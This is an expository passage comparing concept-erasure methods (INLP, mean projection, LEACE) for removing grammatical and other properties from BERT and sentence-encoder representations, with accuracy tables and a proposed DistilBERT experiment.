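Most erasure experiments on encoders concern grammar. Amnesic probing removes a property from BERT's hidden states and measures how well BERT still predicts words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares three ways of removing the property. The oldest, INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until new classifiers fail. For each class, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE also removes about one direction per class and guarantees that no linear information about the property remains.

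The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting the word at each position, with no words masked. Accuracy was 94.12% before any directions were removed. The numbers in brackets show accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Detailed part of speech (45 classes) | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
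| Broad part of speech (12 classes) | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

INLP ruined the predictions for the first two properties, but random removal did even more damage, so the loss can't be attributed to grammar. INLP had used 779 and 765 projections, about as many as BERT-base has dimensions. With the other two methods, random removal made almost no difference, while removing the property clearly lowered accuracy. Adding the correct grammatical labels back to the vectors then raised accuracy to about 97%, which is good evidence that BERT had lost grammatical information rather than something else.

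Removing a single direction can also affect a judgement about sentences. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation from layer 6 of BERT-base, and accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 59% to 45.7%. But averaged over the deeper layers, erasing negation slightly improved the result, apparently because it removed misleading similarities between [CLS] vectors. In 8 of 11 checks across five tasks, erasing a concept mainly affected the tasks related to it.

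Vectors for whole texts often encode information redundantly. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) removed one learned direction from the vectors of several sentence encoders and tested how well classifiers could still predict a text's state-of-mind category. The F1 score of logistic regression fell only from 0.712 to 0.673 for the encoder BGE-large, and from 0.652 to 0.596 for MiniLM, a small encoder. The direction contained relevant information, but the rest of the vector held most of what the classifiers needed.

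Redundancy means that a model can rely on a direction and still do well without it. Conversely, a successful edit proves that a direction can affect the output, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use.

None of these erasure studies tested DistilBERT, but the experiment would be simple. One could remove a suspected formatting direction after layer 3, let the remaining three layers run, and compare the resulting scores with those produced by random changes of the same size. If the scores of plain and elaborately formatted texts move closer together while the ranking within each group stays the same, the head probably relied on that direction.
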